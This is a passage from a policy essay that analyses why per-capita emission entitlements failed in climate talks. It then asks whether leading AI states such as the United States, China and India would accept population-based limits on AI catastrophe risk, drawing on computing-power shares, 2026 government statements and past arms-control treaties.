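|---|---|
| European Union | 20.3% |
| Other industrialised countries and a few allies | 19.1% |
| Other G-77 members | 9.5% |
| Brazil, South Africa and China | 9.2% |
| Small island states | 5.5% |

The delegates who gave equal shares the most weight came from the countries that would have paid. The earlier paper *On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy* (Lange, Vogt and Ziegler, 2006) also found that people from richer countries were more in favour of equal shares in the long run, and described this as contrary to economic self-interest.

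The survey calls for caution because delegates gave personal views, and a European can endorse equal shares by 2050 without paying for permits next year. It also leaves out India, the country most closely identified with the idea, because none of the more than sixty Indian delegates invited took part. Still, if financial interest alone had determined the answers, African or island delegates would have put equal shares near the top. Across all delegates, the highest weights went to rules that made countries pay for their current emissions or their emissions since 1990.

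Fewer than 3 per cent of the delegates put all their points on one rule, and more than 80 per cent gave some weight to at least half of the options. As individuals, they could probably have negotiated a mixture of rules. But if the mixture had used their average weights, population would have counted for only about an eighth of it.

The Montreal Protocol mixed two principles, a per-capita ceiling and each country's own past consumption, without governments having to settle which was fairer. Disagreement about fairness seems to block a treaty mainly when a lot of money depends on the answer. It is therefore more of a complication than a separate cause of the proposals' failure, although it did give every government a respectable reason to refuse.

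### Beneficiaries who did not want a cap

The low weights from developing countries' delegates make more sense given that an entitlement to emit is also a limit on emissions. If the limit put developing countries off, we would expect them to have cited their low emissions per person often, but mostly as a reason to avoid duties, and to have refused even generous allowances.

At Kyoto, the G-77 and China opposed voluntary targets that could have been set above a country's current emissions. India later opposed the African framework, which would have shown that India owed little. In 2007, Rajamani reports, India stressed its low emissions per person and argued that a reduction of 9.7 per cent by 2036 would cost it $2.5 trillion. Equal per-capita shares would not have required such a cut for years.

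For a rough estimate of what India would gain and lose, suppose the equal share starts at today's world average of 4.7 tonnes and falls by 0.1 tonnes a year, while India's emissions per person start at 2.1 tonnes and grow by 4 per cent a year. India would reach its allowance in about thirteen years. Until then it could sell allowances totalling about 18 tonnes per person, which at $22 a tonne comes to about $400 for each Indian, or nearly $600 billion in all. After that it would have to cut emissions or buy allowances. In *SkyShares*, India's gains last longer, until about 2045, but then also turn into costs.

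No large group of rich countries ever proposed to give India an equal share and buy what it did not use, so India did not lose that income by refusing an allowance. As at Kyoto, a developing country could realistically expect only an allowance negotiated from its projected emissions, and refusing one was safer.

Not all poor countries were reluctant to accept limits, however. India itself proposed a ceiling in 1991, the African Group asked for per-capita rights in 1997, and Ethiopia proposed national emission rights in 2013. The first two proposals came before China's emissions rose sharply, and none of the three had the backing of a rich country willing to buy emission rights. Rich countries' unwillingness to pay and poor countries' unwillingness to accept limits probably reinforced each other. Each side could cite the other's refusal to justify its own, without having to test whether the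 other would change its position.

### Tonnes or prices

Cramton, MacKay, Ockenfels and Stoft think governments should have negotiated a carbon price instead of limits on emissions. Any treaty that limits total emissions needs a formula for dividing them, and in two decades governments had found none that everyone would accept. The obvious formula for a price treaty is that every country charges the same price. Each government keeps the revenue from its own carbon tax or permit auctions, so countries don't have to agree on how to divide the rights to emit. A government that argues for a higher price also knows that every other country will have to charge it.

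On this view, negotiations over quantities should break down and negotiations over a common price should do better. Copenhagen fits, because the leaders could agree only after they had taken the global total out of the text. So does Paris, where no country's pledge reduced anyone else's. The Montreal Protocol is a counterexample, since its members accepted national limits on quantities. Kyoto is a partial one, because its members agreed on national targets, but the United States stayed out and several others later gave up. Governments have not adopted a common carbon price for the world, so nobody knows whether bargaining over one would go more smoothly.

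The usual reply is that a common price also needs transfers. DeWeerdt, a journalist, compares a uniform price with letting each country set its own. A uniform price is the cheapest way to cut the world's emissions, but evening out the burden takes very large payments to developing countries, which sometimes see the money as a threat to their sovereignty. Rich countries also do not always pay what they promised. Separate national prices avoid the payments but make the cuts more expensive overall.

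We can check how much this objection matters using figures from Lange and colleagues. At $22 a tonne with no transfers, cutting emissions would cost the G-77 and China 0.07 per cent of their income, the United States 0.06 per cent and the EU 0.03 per cent. The poorest of the three would give up the largest share of its income, which is hard to defend. But bringing its cost down to the world average would take less than $5 billion a year. Paying for all of the group's cuts would cost rich countries about $31 billion, whereas equal shares would have required the group's customers to pay $227 billion.

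The reply is right that governments would still argue about money under a common price, but they would argue about far less of it. Under equal shares, poor countries would also earn money from their spare permits, while compensation under a common price covers only the cost of emissions cuts. A stricter climate target would make all these sums larger. Governments could also start charging the price before agreeing on compensation, whereas they cannot issue permits before deciding who gets them.

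A carbon price can also reproduce equal per-capita shares if governments pool the revenue and pay everyone in the world the same amount. Governments would then have the same dispute over money that they had over emission allowances.

### What the public says it would accept

*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 8,000 people about almost exactly that arrangement. Under the proposed Global Climate Scheme, governments would cap world emissions, auction the permits to companies and use the money for an equal payment to every adult on earth. Typical Americans and Europeans would lose money, and the researchers told respondents how much before asking whether they were in favour. In the United States, 54 per cent said yes, as did 76 per cent across France, Germany, Spain and Britain.

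In an earlier survey, 40,680 people in 20 countries were asked how governments should divide a global carbon budget. In every country a majority supported shares in proportion to population, and grandfathering was the least popular option.

If voters in rich countries had blocked per-capita entitlements, these numbers should have been much lower. People sometimes give pollsters the answer that makes them look good, so Fabre and colleagues tried several ways of catching this:

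- In a list experiment, they asked people only *how many* policies on a list they supported, and gave some of them a list that included the scheme. The difference between the groups implied about the same support as the direct question.
- When they asked about signing a petition whose results would go to the head of government, support fell by 7 points in Europe, to 69 per cent, and hardly changed in the United States.
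- Adding the scheme to a left-of-centre candidate's programme did not cost the candidate a significant number of votes in any country, and gained 11 points in France.

These checks make it hard to dismiss the answers as politeness, but they do not show how the scheme would fare in a campaign. American support dropped by 11 points after people read three arguments for it and six against, and by 7 points when they were only asked to think of pros and cons themselves. About half of Americans still supported it, but real opponents would do more than list arguments. In the 20-country survey, support in rich countries was 28 points lower for a global carbon tax with equal payments than for a tradable carbon budget. Only the question about the tax spelled out what people would pay.

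A national majority would not have been enough in the United States anyway. Support was 74 per cent among people who had voted for Joe Biden and 26 per cent among those who had voted for Donald Trump, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. The scheme also pays individuals. A survey about cash for every adult says little about whether Americans would send $111 billion a year to foreign governments, which is what state-held entitlements would have meant. And opinions from 2021 to 2023 cannot tell us what voters thought in 1992 or 1997. (One of the three researchers, Adrien Fabre, is also treasurer of a group that campaigns for global redistribution, which the paper discloses.)

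Fabre and colleagues suggest that politicians may underestimate public support for equal shares or assume that other countries would refuse, and that wealthy people may keep the idea out of public debate. They did not test these hypotheses. The surveys do show that a government willing to defend equal shares might have found more voters on its side than it expected.

### The explanations case by case

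Cost is the best-supported explanation, because no case clearly contradicts it. Cost alone does not explain why the likely winners did not fight harder, but developing countries' fear of caps does. China's changed interest matters only from Copenhagen onwards, and the form of the bargain fits the later conferences better than the earlier ones. "Partly" in the table means that the explanation accounts for some of what happened but not the main result.

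| Case | Cost to high emitters | Veto | China's changed interest | Rival principles | Reluctant beneficiaries | Bargaining over tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal threshold, 1987 (adopted) | Fits: cheap for rich states | No test: no large state had reason to block it | No test | Against: states combined two principles | Partly: India and China waited for firmer promises of money | Against: states accepted limits on quantities |
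| Climate convention, 1992 | Fits: most rich states rejected a common level | Partly: the idea failed first among developing countries | Against: China would have gained | Partly: vague principles replaced the formula | Partly: India was content without a ceiling | No test: no binding national limits |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Fits: the United States objected strongly | Fits: the Senate could refuse any treaty | Against: China backed India's wording | Partly: several formulas competed | Fits: developing countries refused voluntary targets | Partly: rich states agreed on targets, then fought over trading |
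| Marrakesh, 2001 | Partly: the United States had left, and other rich states still offered no entitlements | Partly: the protocol needed Japan and Russia | Against: China was still below the world average | No test: targets already set | Partly: poor states won a denial of rich states' rights, not rights of their own | No test: targets already set |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Fits: rich states' targets preserved larger shares | Partly: six states blocked adoption, but not over equal shares | Fits: China opposed figures that implied a limit | Fits: budgets with different start years competed | Fits: India opposed a global total too | Fits: leaders agreed once the total was gone |
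| Paris, 2015 | Partly: the United States resisted even a benchmark | Partly: the text had to avoid a Senate vote | Fits: China cited its stage of development | Fits: each state chose its own standard | Fits: India opposed the African framework | Fits: no pledge reduced another state's share |

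## Would leading AI states accept limits based on population?

Under a population-based AI risk limit, governments would agree on the highest yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that the world should accept, then divide that chance among states by population. No government has proposed this rule, and it appears that no published paper has either. But the large powers are now arguing about international rules for AI, and their statements give some idea of how they would respond.

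### A ceiling of one in ten thousand

Suppose governments define a catastrophe as an event in which AI systems kill more than ten million people, or help someone else to do so, and cap the chance of one at 100 in a million a year. If they divided that risk among countries by population, the United States, with 4.2 per cent of the world's people, would be allowed 4.2 in a million. China would be allowed about 17, India 18 and Britain 0.8.

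To check the total, governments would have to combine the national risks, which are written *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on below. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance that every country avoids one:

1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ) ≈ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

Adding up probabilities this small is accurate to about one part in 20,000, as long as the countries' risks are independent.

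A state's share might be too small to use. Suppose that building and running one of the most advanced AI systems carries a risk of at least 20 in a million a year, however careful the developer is. The ceiling would then allow five such projects worldwide, but no state's share would cover even one. India would be 2 in a million short. The United States would have to buy 15.8 in a million, nearly as much as China's entire allowance, before a single American company could start. Unlike coal use, a frontier AI project can't be scaled down to fit a small allowance, so the scheme would depend on trading from the first day.

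### Population and computing power

Nobody can observe how much of the world's AI risk comes from each country. The closest thing people measure is computing power, which developers need to train and run AI systems. It is a rough substitute, since a careless developer with few chips may be more dangerous than a careful one with many.

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including chips made there. An earlier study of 500 machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the shares at 75 and 15 per cent.

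As a rough minimum, India has about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The government's Press Information Bureau reported more than 38,000 advanced chips in a subsidised national pool in early 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's AI chips. The estimate assumes that every chip in the Indian pool is as powerful as an H100. India's real share is higher, because the estimate leaves out private data centres.

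| | Share of world population | Share of AI computing power | Computing share divided by population share | Risk allowance (in a million, per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 72% | 17 | 4.2 |
| China | 17% | 10% | 0.6 | 17 |
| India | 18% | 0.2% (public pool only) | 0.01 | 18 |

In 1991, on the Centre for Science and Environment's numbers, the United States emitted about 5.4 times its permissible amount of carbon dioxide. The Centre set that limit by dividing up only what the sinks could absorb, which was 56 per cent of world emissions. The American share of world emissions was about three times its share of population, whereas its share of computing power is 17 times its share of population. If the AI ceiling also required the world's risk to fall by 44 per cent, and risk were proportional to computing power, the United States would be at about 30 times its allowance.

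China would start below its allowance, as it did in 1991. But its share of computing power is uncertain because many of its chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total.

The shares also depend on whether governments count chips by location, owner or user. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, some of it outside the United States, according to Epoch AI. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* forecasts that India's data centre capacity will at least triple in three years, but mainly to serve foreign customers, because Indian demand is weak. If a treaty counted risk by the location of the chips, an American company's systems in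 Mumbai would use up India's allowance. Counting by the developer's nationality would leave India almost all of its allowance, but the risky systems would still be on its territory.

### What governments said in 2026

The American government has stated its position most clearly. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, led its delegation to the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February. He recalled that Vice President J. D. Vance had used the previous summit to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He then told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026).

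Other officials repeated the message through the year. In June, Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies. On 19 November, Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation".

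This opposition is to international authority more than to rules in general. In the same speech, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), Trump said AI had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that Kratsios called regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national framework.

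China wants more international cooperation on AI. In Shenzhen, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control and for countries to work together on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). In 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 holds that all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI. Luxembourg would therefore have the same right as China, and the initiative sets no limit on that right. Neither the initiative nor Li's proposal specifies an acceptable level of risk.

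India used its summit to ask for wider access. The Press Information Bureau complained that a few companies control most of the advanced AI infrastructure in much of the world, and presented India's subsidised chips, which cost 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour to use, as an alternative. This resembles Agarwal and Narain's complaint about the atmosphere, but India did not go on to demand national shares. The summit's declaration was non-binding, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* says more than 85 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China.

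Britain has gone furthest towards asking for shared limits on what developers may do. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
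- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

None of the guardrails in Burnham's announcement contains a numerical limit. The announcement's figures concern domestic policy, such as a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious cyberattacks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China, but Trump had rejected global regulation less than two weeks before Burnham spoke.

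None of these four governments has accepted a quantitative limit on AI risk, so they have not had to argue about how to divide one. In January 2025 the Biden administration published an export rule that set national quotas for computing power, though only for other countries. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) explains that the rule let India import 50,000 H100-equivalents up to 2027 under one kind of licence, or 100,000 if India and the United States signed an agreement. Approved companies had separate quotas. Switzerland, with about 9 million people, faced the same limit as India. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

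### Tonnes and probabilities

A government can estimate its country's carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes from records of fuel burned, and other governments can check the figure against trade statistics and compare it with their own. But a state's yearly chance of causing an AI catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and well-informed people's estimates of it differ enormously.

Regulators use such probabilities in other fields. In the United States, they want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below about 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers estimate that chance by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, and they can compare the result with thousands of years of combined reactor operation worldwide. AI developers have no comparable record. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced systems, told Burnham that current safety methods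 have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

A decade without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the world was obeying the treaty. If the true risk were at the ceiling, the chance of such a decade would be 99.9 per cent. If it were 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the ceiling, the chance would still be about 90 per cent. Each government would have a strong incentive to hire assessors who found its developers safe, much as Baer and colleagues expected governments to inflate their emission forecasts.

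The AI risk from one country also probably depends on what other countries do. A tonne of carbon dioxide from Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from Gujarat, whatever anyone else emits. But if an American company speeds up its work, a Chinese rival may cut its safety testing to keep up, and the risk from both countries rises. A safety technique from one laboratory can lower the risk everywhere. If an American company publishes a model, and a group in a second country runs it on servers in a third to carry out an attack that kills people in a fourth, a treaty would need a rule for which state's allowance the attack counts against.

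Past AI risk is easier to deal with than past emissions. Carbon dioxide from 1950 is still in the air and reduces what countries can safely emit now, but a risk taken in 2024 that led to no catastrophe doesn't reduce how much risk other countries can safely take. Old models still matter if people keep running them, but a treaty could count that as present risk. Historical responsibility, which gave poorer countries some of their largest claims in climate talks, would therefore add little to an AI allowance. Poorer countries could still argue that rich countries got their lead in AI partly through wealth from earlier unequal growth.

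The moral argument for equal shares also changes. Agarwal and Narain could treat the sinks as a common resource, but it is hard to see a limit on catastrophic risk that way. Everyone shares the danger of being killed, and it is hard to see why people would want an equal right to endanger everyone else. An Indian farmer would benefit from a share of the risk mainly if someone paid for it. The stronger argument is probably that people who create the danger owe something to those who bear it without consent. That could justify equal payments to everyone, but it doesn't require governments to hold tradable rights to cause harm.

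### Why the largest AI states would probably refuse

If national risks matched computing shares and the world were exactly at the ceiling, American developers would account for a risk of 72 in a million and hold an allowance of 4.2 in a million. The United States would have to cut its risk by 94 per cent or buy allowances for 67.8 in a million from other states every year. The Centre's carbon allowance would have required it to cut emissions by 82 per cent without trading, or somewhat less if other countries' unused allowances were counted. Cost best explains why per-capita entitlements failed in climate talks, and the United States would probably face a higher cost under AI risk limits, relative to what it uses.

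It would also go partly to a rival. China would have about 7 in a million to spare, but would be more likely to use them. Its allowance would let its AI sector's risk grow by 70 per cent while the American sector shrank. China would end up with four times the American allowance. An American president would also have to get such a treaty through the Senate.

AI also has more direct military value than most of what a carbon limit affects. A country that burned less coal lost some income, but it seldom had to worry that a neighbour burning coal in secret would defeat it in a war. Governments can use advanced AI for cyberattacks, intelligence and weapons. A state that cheated on an AI limit might gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed, and inspectors who could catch it might also learn its secrets. Trump has repeatedly rejected international governance of AI, warning that it could hold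 the United States back in its race with China. Whether or not the race is wise, a president who believes in it would not accept a population-based limit that gave China the larger allowance.

China might not support the limits either, although the formula favours it. Its interest in per-capita carbon limits faded as its emissions rose, and the same could happen with AI if its share of computing rose from 10 per cent to more than 17. The change could come much faster than with carbon, since a country can install chips in months.

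India would gain the most on paper, but it currently has little use for an allowance. Its existing capacity is badly underused at home, even at subsidised prices, according to Rhodium Group. India would therefore have to sell its share, and the United States, the obvious buyer, has ruled out the kind of treaty that would create such shares. The limit could even hurt India. Investors have committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centres in a year, largely because they expect foreign demand, especially American, to keep growing. A treaty that forced American developers to cut back by 94 per cent would remove many of those customers.

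Most other countries are in an even weaker position. They have no frontier developers and few large data centres, so an allowance would be worth only what they could sell it for. In contrast, even the poorest countries in the climate talks emitted some greenhouse gases and expected to emit more, so they had a practical interest in how much they would be allowed to emit.

### Why they might accept some other limit

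Leaders have more personal reason to fear an AI catastrophe than most leaders in 1992 had to fear climate change. Much of the damage from warming would come after they had left office, and it would fall hardest on poorer countries. An AI catastrophe could kill American and Chinese leaders, or their citizens, while those leaders were in power.

The concentration of computing power strengthens this motive, because a country that creates most of a danger gets a larger part of the benefit from reducing it. If American developers account for 72 in a million of the risk to Americans and halve it, the total falls from 100 to 64 in a million, even if no other country does anything. Halving American carbon dioxide emissions in 1991 would have reduced the world total by only about 7 per cent. The reduction in AI risk depends on rivals not speeding up to take advantage, which is a good reason to want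 an agreement with them.

It also works only if leaders think the danger is real. Burnham apparently does. He spoke of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build themselves without human control, but Trump told the meeting in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good".

An agreement would need few parties. The United States and China have about 82 per cent of AI computing power, so a treaty between the two could cover most of it. Nearly all leading AI chips come from the factories of one company, TSMC in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI. Climate negotiators had to get about 150 governments to agree in 1992. But a small negotiation would leave out most of the countries that would gain from dividing the limit by population, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have an obvious reason to propose this on their behalf.

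AI equipment also changes quickly. A coal-fired power station, by contrast, can run for forty years, so its owners resist any limit that would close it early. Based on chip sales, new AI computing capacity has been doubling every nine months (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Stanford HAI estimates that total world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the capacity in use is less than a year old.

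Governments could therefore change national shares quickly by controlling where new chips go, without making anyone scrap old ones. If the United States stopped adding capacity and the world total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the American share would fall from 72 to 4.2 per cent in less than two and a half years. No American government would agree to stop, but the same arithmetic means that a smaller step, such as slowing growth in one country for a year, could be a real concession while letting owners keep nearly all of what they had already built.

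### Battleships and nuclear weapons

States have accepted numerical limits on their most dangerous weapons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers set ceilings on their capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that then decided wars at sea. The table compares the ceilings with home populations at the time, leaving out colonies and dominions:

| | Capital ship ceiling (tons) | Share of the five-power total | Share of the five home populations |
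|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 31% | 37% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 31% | 16% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18% | 20% |
| France | 175,000 | 10% | 14% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10% | 13% |

The tonnage ratios match home populations more closely than one might expect, except for Britain's, but population had nothing to do with how they were set. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington Naval Conference by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, finished and unfinished, and proposed basing the ratios on each navy's existing strength. Ratios based on home population would have given Japan a larger fleet than Britain, while counting imperial populations would have given Britain several times the tonnage of any other country, mostly because of India.

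Japan wanted a limit of 70 per cent of the American tonnage and accepted 60 after the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications at many of their Pacific bases. Many Japanese officers still resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended in 1936.

A ratio based on existing strength would be much harder to agree on today. The ratio of American to Chinese computing power is about 5 to 0.7, and Japan resented a ratio of 5 to 3 under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. China would probably want equal ceilings, like those in the New START treaty of 2010, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, although the American population was more than twice as large. But Russia already had about as many warheads as the United States when it signed.

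The naval powers also competed where the treaty set no limit. It restricted the size of each cruiser but not the number, so they built more. AI developers could respond to a limit on chips by making better use of each one. Stanford HAI describes an open model that achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). An inspector can count data centers much as a naval attaché could count battleships, but the software inside can improve without any visible change.

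The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 used a simpler criterion, recognising as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other states that joined promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Britain qualified with less than 2 per cent of the world's people at the time, while India, with about 15 per cent, did not. India called the treaty discriminatory and has never joined.

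More than 180 states agreed to have no nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though it let five states keep theirs. Most had none to give up, and each gained some safety from its neighbours' promise not to acquire them. The treaty also gave them a claim to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the five to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, though it set no date. An AI treaty like this would let a few states keep their frontier developers, and would bar the rest from frontier development but offer them access to the results. That would be far from equal shares, but states have joined a treaty like it, and none has ever accepted a limit on dangerous technology in proportion to its population.

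### Devices from climate law

Pledges states write for themselves look the easiest to transfer from climate agreements to AI. They need no formula, and even a government that objects to outside authority can make a pledge. The Manchester Compact's openness and independent checks would also resemble the reporting on pledges under the Paris Agreement, with independent experts added. Each government could publish the level of AI risk it would accept from its developers and explain how it enforced that level.

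The pledges could easily add up to too much risk. If five states each promised to keep their risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, which sounds strict, the world's limit would be 1 in 2,000. Without an agreed way to measure risk, nobody could be sure of that sum. The five-year Paris timetable would also be far too slow. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would be about 390 times as large by the next round.

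A threshold could work better if it applied to the size of a project instead of a country's average per person. The Montreal Protocol could use kilograms per person because harm to the ozone layer came from the combined use of chemicals by millions of people, but a single AI project may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If a treaty exempted every country with less than one H100-equivalent per thousand people, about half the world average, India could have nearly 1.5 million of them without any obligations. That would be enough for seven computers the size of xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and was the largest in the world in March 2025. A limit per project would apply to the first of them.

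Exempting everyone below such a limit would spare hospitals, universities and ordinary companies from reporting, and most countries would have few duties until someone built a very large data centre there. That country's exemption would have to end as soon as construction began, or developers would build where the rules were weakest.

Countries that agreed to stay out of frontier development would want something in return, as India and China did before they joined the Montreal Protocol. Rhodium Group expects India to insist on reliable access to frontier models in any closer partnership with the United States, and in New Delhi Kratsios was already urging other countries to build their AI on American technology. A fund or a supply agreement could give countries access to models and chips on the condition that they accept inspections.

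Governments could share out some computing capacity by population at fairly low cost. If they set aside 1 per cent of the world's capacity for this, 171,000 H100-equivalents would be available and India would get about 30,000, close to the size of its present national pool. At about $35,000 a chip, which is what Colossus cost, the hardware would cost roughly $6 billion. Since India already has chips it does not fully use, it might prefer to take its share as access to models or as money. The United States could still object to paying for the scheme, but it would not have to give up any allowance, because the scheme would not set allowances.
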